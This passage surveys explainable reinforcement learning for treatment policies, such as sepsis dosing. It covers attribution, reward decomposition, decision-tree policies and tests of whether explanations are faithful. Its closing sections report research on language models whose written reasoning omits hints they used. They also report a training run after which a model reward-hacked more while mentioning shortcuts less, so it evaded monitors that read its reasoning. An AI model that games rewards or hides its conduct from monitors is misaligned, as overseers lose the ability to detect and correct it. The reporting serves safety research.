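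The sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(C) is the output when the policy has only those inputs. This is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when input i is added. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with all the inputs and the output with none.

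In the example with pressure and lactate, suppose half of all patients get treatment, so the probability of treatment is 0.5 when the policy has neither reading. Either abnormal reading raises it to 1. Each reading adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets the average, 0.25, as its score.

A policy that ignores lactate can produce the same scores. If lactate is high in exactly those patients whose pressure is low, knowing the lactate reveals the pressure, and therefore the advice. An engineer who wants to know whether the policy uses lactate would then draw the wrong conclusion from its score of 0.25. Filling in missing readings independently of each other avoids this, and gives pressure 0.5 and lactate 0. But it also means running the policy on patients with low pressure and normal lactate. The data contain no such patients, so the policy's output for them may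 be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach, and insist that users understand the assumption behind whichever they use.

Shapley values also depend on which output they explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish the choice of action, the estimate of future reward and the reward that the policy actually achieves. In the toy problem, suppose that blood pressure is the only input, that half of all decisions concern patients with low pressure, and that the rest concern stable patients. The best policy gives a small dose at low pressure and otherwise waits. Without the reading, it would do each half the time. For a patient with low pressure, the reading then gets three different scores:

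| Output explained | Without the reading | With the reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: probability of a small dose | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Q-value of the policy's recommendation | 8.54 | 8.03 | −0.51 |
| Performance: return the policy achieves | 5.37 | 8.03 | +2.66 |

The Q-value score is negative because low pressure predicts a worse future than average. A doctor could easily misread the negative score as a reason against the dose. The performance score is large because, without the reading, the policy would leave half of these patients untreated at each step.

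Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so every square scores zero for the predicted result, even when two of the opponent's marks force the next move. According to *BXRL* (2026), performance scores can also be zero for an input that strongly affects how the situation develops but not which action is best. For example, an illness that raised the risk of death equally under every dose would score zero.

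A hospital committee cannot get an overview by averaging the action scores, because Beechey and colleagues prove that the average over all the policy's decisions is always zero. In the toy problem, for example, the reading adds 0.5 to the probability of a small dose for patients with low pressure and subtracts 0.5 for stable patients.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a calculation for every subset of the inputs, or about 281 trillion per patient for the AI Clinician's 48 variables. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one neural network to estimate the output for any subset of inputs and a second to predict the Shapley values, so each new explanation takes a single run of the second network. They tested the method on a code-breaking game. In a small version with 53 states, the estimates were close to the exact values. In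 a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training was stable, but nobody can compute the exact values to check the estimates, and a low training error shows only that the second network reproduces the first one's approximations.

The networks also learn best from data that the policy itself generated, and an untested medical policy has no such data. Reweighting data from earlier policies reduced the error, but the networks were still less accurate than those trained on fresh data.

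Attribution methods suit engineers checking whether a policy depends on an odd input. They are less useful to a doctor choosing between two doses, because a list of influential readings does not show what either dose would do.

### Why this dose and not another?

The quickest way to compare the actions is by their Q-values, which takes no extra computation if the policy already calculates them. At low pressure in the toy problem, they are 8.03 for the small dose, 7.13 for the large dose and 5.89 for waiting. But the gap of 0.90 between the two doses is in reward points, which mean little to a doctor, and it combines benefit and harm in one number. If the policy comes from conservative Q-learning, the gap may also partly reflect how rarely doctors chose a dose.

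Reward decomposition splits the gap into its causes. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, learn a separate Q-value for each part of the reward, and these add up to the total. Take a single step of the toy problem at low pressure, with a penalty for harm of only 1 point:

| Dose | From stabilisation | From harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
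| Large | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Small | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Difference | +0.25 | −0.08 | +0.17 |

The large dose scores 0.17 higher because better stabilisation adds 0.25 and the extra harm subtracts only 0.08. This gives a doctor who considers serious harm far worse than one unstable period a specific reason to reject the advice.

The same table shows how the actions would compare under other priorities. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) describes a system whose users can change the weights of the reward components after training and see how the ranking of actions changes. In the toy problem, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 turns the large dose's lead of 0.17 into a deficit of 0.55. Over several steps, this reweighting is only approximate, because the component values are still calculated as if later doses follow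 the old policy.

A reward with many parts can produce too many bars to read in the time available. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, plus the fewest disadvantages needed to show that each of those advantages was necessary. This explanation can omit the disadvantage that matters most. Suppose the large dose is ahead by 0.25 on stabilisation and 0.03 on length of stay, but behind by 0.10 on cost and 0.08 on harm. Stabilisation alone outweighs both disadvantages. The explanation then needs only one disadvantage, and the method picks the largest, which is cost. The doctor would see stabilisation weighed against cost, with no mention of harm, so a medical display should include harm whatever its size.

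The components must also assume the same future actions. In an older algorithm, each component assumed that the program's next action would be the best one for that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this algorithm in a grid containing gold, treasure and cliffs. The program reached the square below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. This happened because its value for gold assumed a later trip to the gold and its value for treasure assumed a later trip to the treasure, so the total counted both. The equivalent error in medicine would be to count both the benefits of large doses and the safety of small ones when estimating a patient's future. Juozapaitis and colleagues' algorithm chooses the next action with the highest total value and uses that action to update every component. They prove that the components converge to the correct values when the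 Q-values are stored in a table.

Even correct components can surprise a doctor. In the full toy problem, with a penalty of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the small dose scores 0.90 higher than the large dose at low pressure. Of that, 0.71 comes from less harm and 0.19 from better stabilisation. Yet the large dose is more likely to stabilise the patient at the next step, with a probability of 85 per cent against 60 per cent for the small dose. The small dose does better on stabilisation in the long run because patients who suffer serious harm have no stable periods afterwards.

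Reward decomposition needs a reward with meaningful parts and a separate set of Q-values for each part. The original AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival, so its chart would have a single bar. Errors in the records also carry over into the components. If the only large doses in the records went to five stable patients who happened to avoid harm, the harm bar for that dose would be close to zero. When the estimates are sound, the method suits doctors weighing a trade-off and engineers checking whether the reward matches what they intended.

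A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the patient's readings that would have led to different advice. For example, the system would have recommended waiting if blood pressure had been 68 instead of 61. This helps a doctor who doubts a measurement, because it shows whether a plausible sensor error could reverse the recommendation. The software only has to run the policy repeatedly to find such a change, but the search can take many runs, and it needs patient data to rule out combinations of readings that never occur together. A doctor might also mistake the example for a treatment target and conclude that a patient whose pressure reaches 68 needs nothing more. Saulières notes that reinforcement learning has relatively few methods of this type.

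### What will happen next?

A Q-value adds up the whole future and so conceals when things are likely to happen. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split it back into steps:

Q(s, a) = O₀ + γ × O₁ + γ² × O₂ + …

Here O₀ is the expected reward from the present step, O₁ from the one after, and so on. The same method can predict events, such as a fall in blood pressure, instead of rewards. It learns from recorded steps and needs no simulator. The forecast for three steps ahead, for instance, is the average two-step forecast from the states that may come next. However, the method needs a separate set of estimates for each outcome and each step.

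For a toy patient with low pressure, the forecasts below assume that all later decisions follow the best policy.

| Steps from now | Stable after small dose | Stable after large dose | Harmed by then, small dose | Harmed by then, large dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 83.8% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 83.3% | 3.1% | 10.2% |

The large dose works faster, but by the third step more patients are stable after the small one. Of the methods here, a table like this probably comes closest to how doctors already compare treatments. It still depends on accurate records and on what the doctor does later. These three steps also contribute only 1.72 of the small dose's Q-value of 8.03.

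An older approach shows the single most likely course of events. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this can leave out much of what might happen. In the toy problem, the most likely course after either dose is that the patient becomes stable and stays stable, so the two explanations would be identical and neither would include the 10 per cent risk of harm.

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) builds a tree of possible futures for an operator who can override the advice. The software samples several actions from the policy, simulates the result of each distinct action, and repeats this from every new state up to a chosen depth. It then turns the most common path and the main alternative into text. Gozlan and Goldman demonstrate it on a simulated road junction, where a person decides whether to follow the recommended traffic signals.

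The method needs a simulator, and the tree grows quickly. With 25 possible treatments at each step, a three-step tree can require more than 16,000 simulated results. The published algorithm also simulates each action only once per state, so in the toy problem, nine out of ten trees would show no immediate harm after a large dose.

The number of draws on each branch is also easy to misread, because it measures neither the chance of success nor the strength of the evidence. For a policy based on Q-values, Gozlan and Goldman convert the values into probabilities with an exponential formula, which gives the small dose 66 per cent of the draws at low pressure. Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise that share to 99.99 per cent without changing the best policy.

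Causal models can explain the steps between an action and its expected outcome. Gozlan and Goldman describe a method by Madumal and colleagues that starts from a diagram of which variables affect which others and learns the strength of each link during training. For a vasopressor, the explanation might be that the drug raises blood pressure, which improves blood flow to the kidneys. The method can also contrast this chain with the one expected from another dose. Doctors are used to this kind of reasoning, and fitting the links usually takes little computation compared with training the policy.

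However, someone has to supply the diagram. If it omits the fact that the drug can reduce blood flow to the fingers and gut, every explanation will omit it too. Hidden confounding in hospital records can also give a link the wrong sign.

### Where did the advice come from?

Some methods trace a recommendation back to the training records. One test is to remove a record, retrain the policy and see whether the advice changes. This fails in the toy problem, where the records include five large doses that, by luck, did not harm stable patients. If any one of these records is removed, the other four still show no harm, so the policy still recommends the large dose. Each record therefore appears to have no influence, even though the five together determine the advice.

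Shapley values can also solve this problem if they are calculated for records instead of inputs. Since any one of the five records is enough to produce the recommendation, each gets a fifth of the credit. The calculation requires retraining the policy on many subsets of the data, so researchers use approximations, but Gozlan and Goldman note that even these take a lot of computation. They also point out that the usual version measures each record's contribution to the policy's overall performance, which does not explain an individual decision.

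If the policy is a table, like the AI Clinician's, the system can explain a recommendation with much less computation by counting the patients in the same group who received the recommended dose and reporting what happened to them. A doctor who learns that the advice depends on five people has good reason to be sceptical, and could not learn this from a Q-value of 10. These figures can still mislead if those patients were healthier in ways that nobody recorded.

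Tracing advice to records is most useful to engineers looking for faulty data and investigators after an accident. Both need the original training set, which a hospital that bought the system may not have.

### How does the policy behave overall?

A committee that has to approve a policy cannot read an explanation of every possible recommendation. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects a few short sequences that show the policy at important moments. It scores each state by

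importance = highest Q-value in the state − lowest Q-value in the state

and shows what happened around the states with the highest scores. A wrong choice there would cost the most, at least according to the Q-values. The scores are cheap to calculate, and a variant from the same paper also avoids showing several similar moments.

In the toy problem, the stable state scores 3.73 and low pressure scores 2.14. A summary with room for one moment would therefore show a doctor leaving a stable patient alone. That is an easy decision, and it scores highly only because a large dose would be so harmful.

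Errors in the Q-values cause a more serious problem. After the five lucky cases, the policy recommends large doses for stable patients. Its Q-values for the three options in that state are almost equal, at 9.8 to 10, so the state's importance falls to 0.2, compared with 2.26 for low pressure. The summary would leave out the one state in which the policy gives dangerous advice. A committee should also ask for examples chosen in other ways, such as random cases and cases where the policy disagrees with doctors.

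HIGHLIGHTS also needs sequences in which the policy made the decisions. A policy trained only on records has not been used to treat anyone, so its developers have to simulate patients or search for past treatment that matches its advice. Saulières also discusses imitating a complex policy with a readable one, such as a small decision tree, so that a committee can read an approximation of the whole policy.

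### Explanations written by language models

Charts and scores take training to read, so developers have begun to use language models to write short rationales. A typical system gives the model the patient's recent data and the recommended treatment, and asks it to connect the two. R-LLMC, a system for treating sepsis that appeared in November 2026, takes particular care over the order of these steps. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe how it works at each four-hour decision:

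1. Software writes 20 clinical variables as labelled text, such as a heart rate of 74 marked as normal.
2. A language model trained to imitate doctors gives a probability to each of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid, and the system draws eight candidates.
3. A separate numerical network, trained on survival with a method similar to implicit Q-learning, makes two estimates of each candidate's value. The system sets aside candidates for which the two estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none, and selects the one with the highest value.
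4. A second language model receives the selected treatment and up to four recent sets of observations, and writes the rationale.

The treatment is fixed before the explanation is written, so persuasive text cannot change the dose. Developers can also retrain the writing model to use clearer language without altering the policy. Because the text does not affect the choice, the probability of each treatment has an exact formula, which off-policy evaluation can use.

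The order does not make the rationale a true account of the choice, because the model that writes it does not receive the value estimates that decided between the candidates. Suppose the first language model gives a treatment a probability of 10 per cent, but the numerical network ranks it highest. The chance that it appears among eight draws is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, so the system would recommend it more often than not. The deciding reason would be its estimated value, yet the rationale could cite only the patient's readings. Pei and colleagues say that the text is not an account of the computation or a guarantee that the treatment is right. Separate tests of faithfulness are needed to establish how far any explanation matches the policy.

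Another model wrote the original explanations used as training examples, with access to each patient's full record, including the outcome. Pei and colleagues removed the outcomes and checked the statements against data available at the time of each decision, but they acknowledge that some hindsight may remain. A rationale could therefore sound more certain than the evidence allowed.

In a test on 1,000 decisions, the writing model's rationales mentioned shock more often as lactate rose and kidney problems more often as creatinine rose, with similar patterns for breathing and fluid. This suggests that the text reflects the readings on the screen. The test did not examine whether those readings determined the dose, and no clinicians took part. In one illustration, the system recommends the highest level of fluid for a patient with stable blood pressure, normal lactate and a lot of fluid already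 given, and an imagined reviewer lowers the dose. Showing the data beside the rationale could help a real doctor catch such an error, which they might miss if they read only the rationale.

Evidence for the treatments themselves is also weak. On 500 held-out patients, R-LLMC had an estimated value of 0.88, against 0.67 for the doctors, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the effective sample size was 1.9. At a second hospital, in Beijing, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Replacing the first language model with an ordinary neural network gave similar estimates at the first hospital, so the language model's main contribution is to make the system's inputs and outputs easier to read.

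Written rationales suit doctors who need to see quickly how the data relate to the dose, and generating a new one every four hours is feasible. The exact treatment probabilities are more useful for an audit. Pei and colleagues used them to map when R-LLMC would start each drug, and found that it recommended vasopressors mostly for patients with low blood pressure and high lactate.

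## Can the policy itself be made simple enough to read?

An explanation computed after training can misdescribe the policy. An interpretable policy avoids this because a person can read it directly. Its most common form is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The best policy in the toy problem is a tree with one test. It gives a small dose if blood pressure is low and otherwise waits.

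Researchers have two ways to obtain a readable policy. In policy distillation, they first train a neural network and then fit a simpler policy to its decisions. In direct learning, they train the simple policy from the start. Saulières counts 34 papers that use distillation and 54 that use direct learning.

A distilled tree removes the need for a separate explanation only if the hospital uses the tree to make recommendations. If the network still makes the recommendations and the doctor only sees the tree, the tree is another post hoc explanation and may be wrong about the patient at hand.

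### Copying a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a distillation method that many later papers build on or compete with. It works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy and collect the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
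3. Give each state a weight equal to the Q-value of the best action minus the Q-value of the worst.
4. Draw a training set from all the collected states, picking those with high weights more often.
5. Fit a new tree to this set with a standard algorithm and return to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

Step 1 runs the tree because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visits, and without examples from those states the tree cannot learn to recover. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 simple policies and found that training only on states the network visited gave worse results. On a hospital ward, though, step 1 would mean using unfinished trees to choose patients' treatment. A medical version would have to run on an environment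 model instead, and would inherit that model's errors.

The weights matter because a small tree cannot copy every decision, and some decisions matter far more than others. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a side door near the left end that leads to a large prize, and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the network. Choosing the policy that agrees with the network most often would therefore select the one that always walks left.

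In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, including leaves, to get a perfect score of 21. DAgger, an older method that treats all disagreements alike, needed 7,967.

The weight is still only a rough guide, because it is based on the worst possible mistake, which the tree may not make. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same formula to score importance, so the weights in the toy problem are again 3.73 for the stable state and 2.14 for low pressure. Suppose 70 per cent of the collected states are stable and the tree has a single leaf, so every patient gets the same advice. The weights then favour waiting. But a small dose for everyone would be the better policy, because giving it to a stable patient loses only 0.09 in value, while waiting at low pressure loses 2.14.

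### Proofs about the copied trees

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly because they are easy to verify. A tree divides all possible states into regions with simple boundaries and one rule for each, and a solver can search these regions for a case that breaks the specification.

They tested this on a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, they had to show that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again. But the solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. The original network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. The team added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer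 action when the ball starts near the edge, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about 5 seconds.

Their other proofs covered less. In cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a tree with only three nodes got a perfect score. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that this tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. A second tree, copied from a conventional controller, provably returns the pole to balance from a small region around the upright position, again under an approximation.

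For the original Pong they had no model of the game, so they measured how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states, and had not finished after an hour for the fifth. A medical decision tree would be just as quick to check for this stability, but proving that it avoids harm would require a model of the patient.

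### Learning a tree directly

After VIPER, *MoËT* (2019) copied a network into several trees, each covering part of the state space, but much of the recent research does not copy a network.

Vos and Verwer (2023) show why in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, using a test in which a player crosses slippery ice dotted with holes. The best unrestricted policy often crosses the right side of the grid, so VIPER's tree used some of its few leaves to copy what the policy does there. The tree never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on its own route. It scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible, while a tree of the same depth that they optimised directly scored 0.68.

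Their method, OMDT, needs a known MDP. Its variables include how often the policy takes each action in each state. One set of constraints makes these frequencies consistent with the transition probabilities, and another makes every action come from a single tree. A solver then searches for the tree with the highest return and, given enough time, proves that no tree of that size does better. With at most seven tests, OMDT came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of 13 small problems. It did at least as well as VIPER in 11, but proved its tree optimal in only 7 within two hours.

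Two newer methods break this search into parts. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of every state under the current tree, searches for the best tree given those values, and repeats. In one-hour runs on nine problems with up to 7,958 states, SPOT beat OMDT on five and lost on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it won five, lost three and tied one. The percentage gains can mislead, since one reported gain of 506 per cent is a rise in score from 0.0005 to 0.0029. On another problem, though, the score rose substantially, from 0.05 to 0.64.

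*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents dtPaynt, a program that searches for the best decision tree of a chosen depth. It starts with the best policy of any form and checks whether a tree of that depth can represent it. If not, it divides the possible trees into two groups and repeats the process in each. It discards a group when even an unrestricted policy based on it could not beat the best tree found so far. On the larger problems in the paper's comparison, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT did not beat dtPaynt at any depth.

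Gradient methods do not need the transition probabilities, but trees are hard to train this way. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves every action unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which uses exact thresholds to choose actions but treats them as smooth curves when it calculates how to adjust them. SYMPOL trains the final tree directly, so there is no copying step to introduce errors. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the same approach with two standard training algorithms. An older alternative, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), changes the task so that the program has to request information before it acts, and its sequence of requests forms a tree.

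These methods still face the difficulties of learning from hospital records. OMDT, SPOT and dtPaynt would find trees that work well for a model estimated from the records, even if that model were inaccurate. Each SYMPOL training run took a million steps of trial and error, which would be acceptable only in a simulator.

### Policies written as programs

A short program can include calculations, such as changing a dose in proportion to a change in blood pressure. A tree with a fixed dose at each leaf would need many leaves to approximate this.

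In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues write policies in a small programming language designed for the task. They train a network and then search for a program that makes similar decisions. In a car-racing simulator, the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and adapt more easily to conditions absent from training. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) converts networks into tree-shaped programs whose tests can combine several inputs. It reports that these programs perform as well as the networks and that people can edit them.

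To compare trees, formulas and small networks fairly, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each as a plain list of operations in Python. They estimated how hard a single recommendation is to follow from the time taken to compute one action, and how hard the whole policy is to read from the file size. Trees tended to be fast, because each decision uses only one path, but could have larger files than small networks. No form had the best balance of performance and simplicity on every task. For example, a small network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree at Pong.

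### Does a readable policy perform worse?

The amount of performance lost by keeping a policy simple varies widely. The table compares small trees with trees that reproduce the best unrestricted policy exactly. A score of 0 means random choice and 1 means the best possible result. Vos and Verwer tested the navigation problem, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the others.

| Problem | Tests in the exact tree | Tests in the small tree | Score of the small tree |
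|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a three-dimensional grid | 68 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Protocol for sharing a network | 236 | 22 | 0.99 |
| Protocol for reaching consensus | about 380 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Protocol for connecting devices | 12 | 8 | 0.85 |
| PAC-MAN | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |

The number of states in a problem is a poor predictor of how large a tree it needs. The network-sharing problem has 1.5 million states but needs only 22 tests to come within 1 per cent of the best result, because most of the detail in the larger tree hardly affects performance. However, the last improvement can require a much larger tree. In Pong, VIPER scored 20 with 127 nodes but needed six times as many to score 21.

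Learning a tree directly gives similarly mixed results. SYMPOL, which does this, produced trees averaging about 50 nodes. They matched a neural network at cart-pole, where both scored 500, but at landing a spacecraft they scored −57 and the network scored 241. A score of 200 counts as success on that task. Trees copied from a network did worse there, scoring −150 or below. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit problems with distinct categories better than those governed by physical relationships. Doses and vital signs vary continuously, so medicine may be among the harder cases.

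Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be. Some fairly simple policies could play Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none could solve a submarine game with 180. The AI Clinician falls between the two, with 48 variables.

A simple policy can score well and still harm more patients than the best policy does. In the toy problem, a tree with no tests, which gives everyone a small dose, scores 0.90 for patients who start with low pressure. Over six steps it harms 7.4 per cent of them, about twice the 3.6 per cent harmed under the best policy. Anyone who accepts a simpler policy for readability should therefore compare harm rates as well as returns.

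### When a tree stops being readable

A doctor checking one recommendation has to follow only one path through the tree, which is manageable in a tree ten levels deep because it means at most ten comparisons. A committee reading the whole tree might have to read up to 1,023 tests. VIPER's tree for playing Pong perfectly has 385 leaves, and its tree for a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes. Marton and colleagues consider trees of this size suitable for automatic verification rather than for reading.

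A very small tree may also have too few leaves to recommend every treatment that patients need. A tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, so it can recommend at most eight of the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

The reader also has to understand what the tests mean. Xiong and colleagues describe a tree policy that makes a tiger chase an antelope around a grid. Eight rules cover all 625 states, and each rule uses the animals' positions, so a reader can see the strategy. A doctor would learn nothing from an equally short tree that tested whether a patient belonged to group 412 of the AI Clinician's 750 groups. Oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of several readings with a threshold, are often smaller than ordinary ones, but a doctor cannot easily judge whether the weights make sense.

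Some trees are small because some actions are chosen at random. For one problem with a million states, dtPaynt found an optimal policy with no tests, while the exact tree had about 393,000. The smaller policy uses a single action wherever it is available and a random one elsewhere. This works when the remaining choices make no difference, but a doctor who received a random dose recommendation could not find a reason for it in the tree.

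File sizes and node counts do not measure whether people understand a policy. Kohler and colleagues used no human participants, but they note that their timing results agree with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Saulières cites a user study by Silva and colleagues that found decision trees more interpretable than a neural network. One piece of evidence that people can correct such policies is the repair of the simplified Pong tree, but the researchers who repaired it had also built the system.

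### Readable rules from biased records

Marton and colleagues also corrected a policy, after training SYMPOL to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. The program succeeded consistently, but its tree contained no rule for finding the goal. It had learned to follow a wall and not step into lava, which worked because the layout never changed. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the program got stuck. They then retrained it on random layouts, and the new tree included rules for recognising the goal. Other kinds of policy failed in the same way, but the fault would have been much harder to see in a neural network before the layout changed.

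The researchers could spot this error because they knew what a correct rule should contain. Bias in hospital records is harder to recognise. In the earlier example of 400 patients, doctors gave a drug mostly to the severely ill. Suppose now that the drug cuts mortality in that group from 60 to 40 per cent, but nobody records severity. In the records, 73 of the 200 treated patients died, compared with 21 of the 200 untreated patients.

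A decision tree trained on these records would recommend against the drug. Its one-line rule would describe the policy exactly, and a doctor unfamiliar with the drug might find it plausible. Even careful reading would not reveal that a test for severity is missing, and printing the death counts beside the rule would make the rule more convincing.

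## Why does a good explanation not show that a policy is safe?

A doctor could understand the one-line rule against the drug completely and still not know that following it would lead to deaths. An explanation usually covers one patient and the readings behind one recommendation, whereas a safety claim covers every state that patients can reach under the policy and what happens to them after each action.

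In the toy problem with a penalty of only 1 point for harm, the policy recommends the large dose at low pressure. Reward decomposition, which splits a score by type of outcome, shows that the large dose scores higher than its alternative because better stabilisation adds 0.25 and extra harm subtracts 0.08. Both numbers are right, but the large dose harms 10 per cent of patients at the next step, twice a limit of 5 per cent. The explanation doesn't show this because it only compares the dose with its alternative, and the limit applies to the dose's own risk.

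Even a complete explanation of a policy does not show that it is safe, because safety also depends on how patients respond. "Give a small dose if pressure is low and otherwise wait" fully describes the best toy policy, which harms 3.6 per cent of patients who start with low pressure over six steps. Suppose that on another ward the small dose has an immediate risk of 6 per cent instead of 2, and the extra harm comes from patients who would otherwise have stayed at low pressure. The same policy would harm 10 per cent of patients there, even though its description would be identical.

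### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Those explanations were at least accurate, which many are not. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps, or heat maps of influential pixels. Of 90 papers reviewed, 11 relied on such maps to make a total of 46 claims about game-playing programs. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the program's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that a program had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

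Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They reasoned that if a program has learned to recognise an object, the highlight should move with the object. Most saliency methods blur or cover pixels, which creates images the game could never produce. The team instead used versions of two Atari games that let them change the game itself.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the maps highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks. A popular explanation was that the program had learned to aim at such gaps. When the team moved the bricks sideways, the highlight on the gap weakened if they moved them one way and strengthened if they moved them the other. The highlight therefore depended on the gap's position as well as its presence.

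The second test used Amidar, a game similar to PAC-MAN. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the program used the score to find its way around. The team froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes made the program play worse to varying degrees, but the highlight on the score hardly changed, so someone looking at the maps could not have told which changes did the most damage.

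The third explanation, that the program playing Amidar had learned to spot approaching danger, is the closest to a safety claim. Enemies seemed to be highlighted more when they were near the player. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent link between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly they were highlighted.

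These experiments covered two games and one training algorithm, so they do not show how often such explanations are wrong. People may also have drawn the wrong conclusions from maps that correctly identified the pixels affecting the output. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

Later work tested the maps without relying on human interpretation. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on four games, using two tests:

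- They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. A faithful map should change a great deal, because the policy it describes no longer exists. One method's maps changed little when the team randomised the output layer, which has the most influence on the decision. Its formula measured changes in all the actions instead of the chosen one, and correcting this largely solved the problem.
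- They hid the whole image and uncovered it gradually, starting with the parts that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the policy's preference for its original action should return quickly.

No method did well in every version of the second test. In two of the four games, randomly generated maps did better than all five methods at identifying what mattered to the choice of action when random noise covered the hidden parts. Two of the methods improved after a change to how they altered the image, but they then did little better than random maps when the test used black instead of noise. The test is therefore an uncertain measure of faithfulness. For patient records, the equivalent of choosing between noise and black is choosing what to put in place of a missing reading.

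*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) turns a similar test into a training target. It trains a network to highlight inputs so that the policy gives nearly the same output from those inputs alone. This may produce better maps, but a good score on that test is weaker evidence because the method was optimised for it.

Researchers can test written explanations too. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, convert a language model's account of a policy into explicit rules that they can run and score. The rules performed satisfactorily on some tasks. Such checks are still uncommon for sequential decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent evaluation frameworks are mainly designed for rankings of the inputs behind single predictions.

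Another test is for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four.

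### Explanations that training has made more acceptable

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task, in a small training run that put direct pressure on a language model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

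During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

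The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still of some use. Naru News reports that in OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 per cent of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 per cent. When training penalised another model's reasoning, that model stopped mentioning cheating but continued to do some of it.

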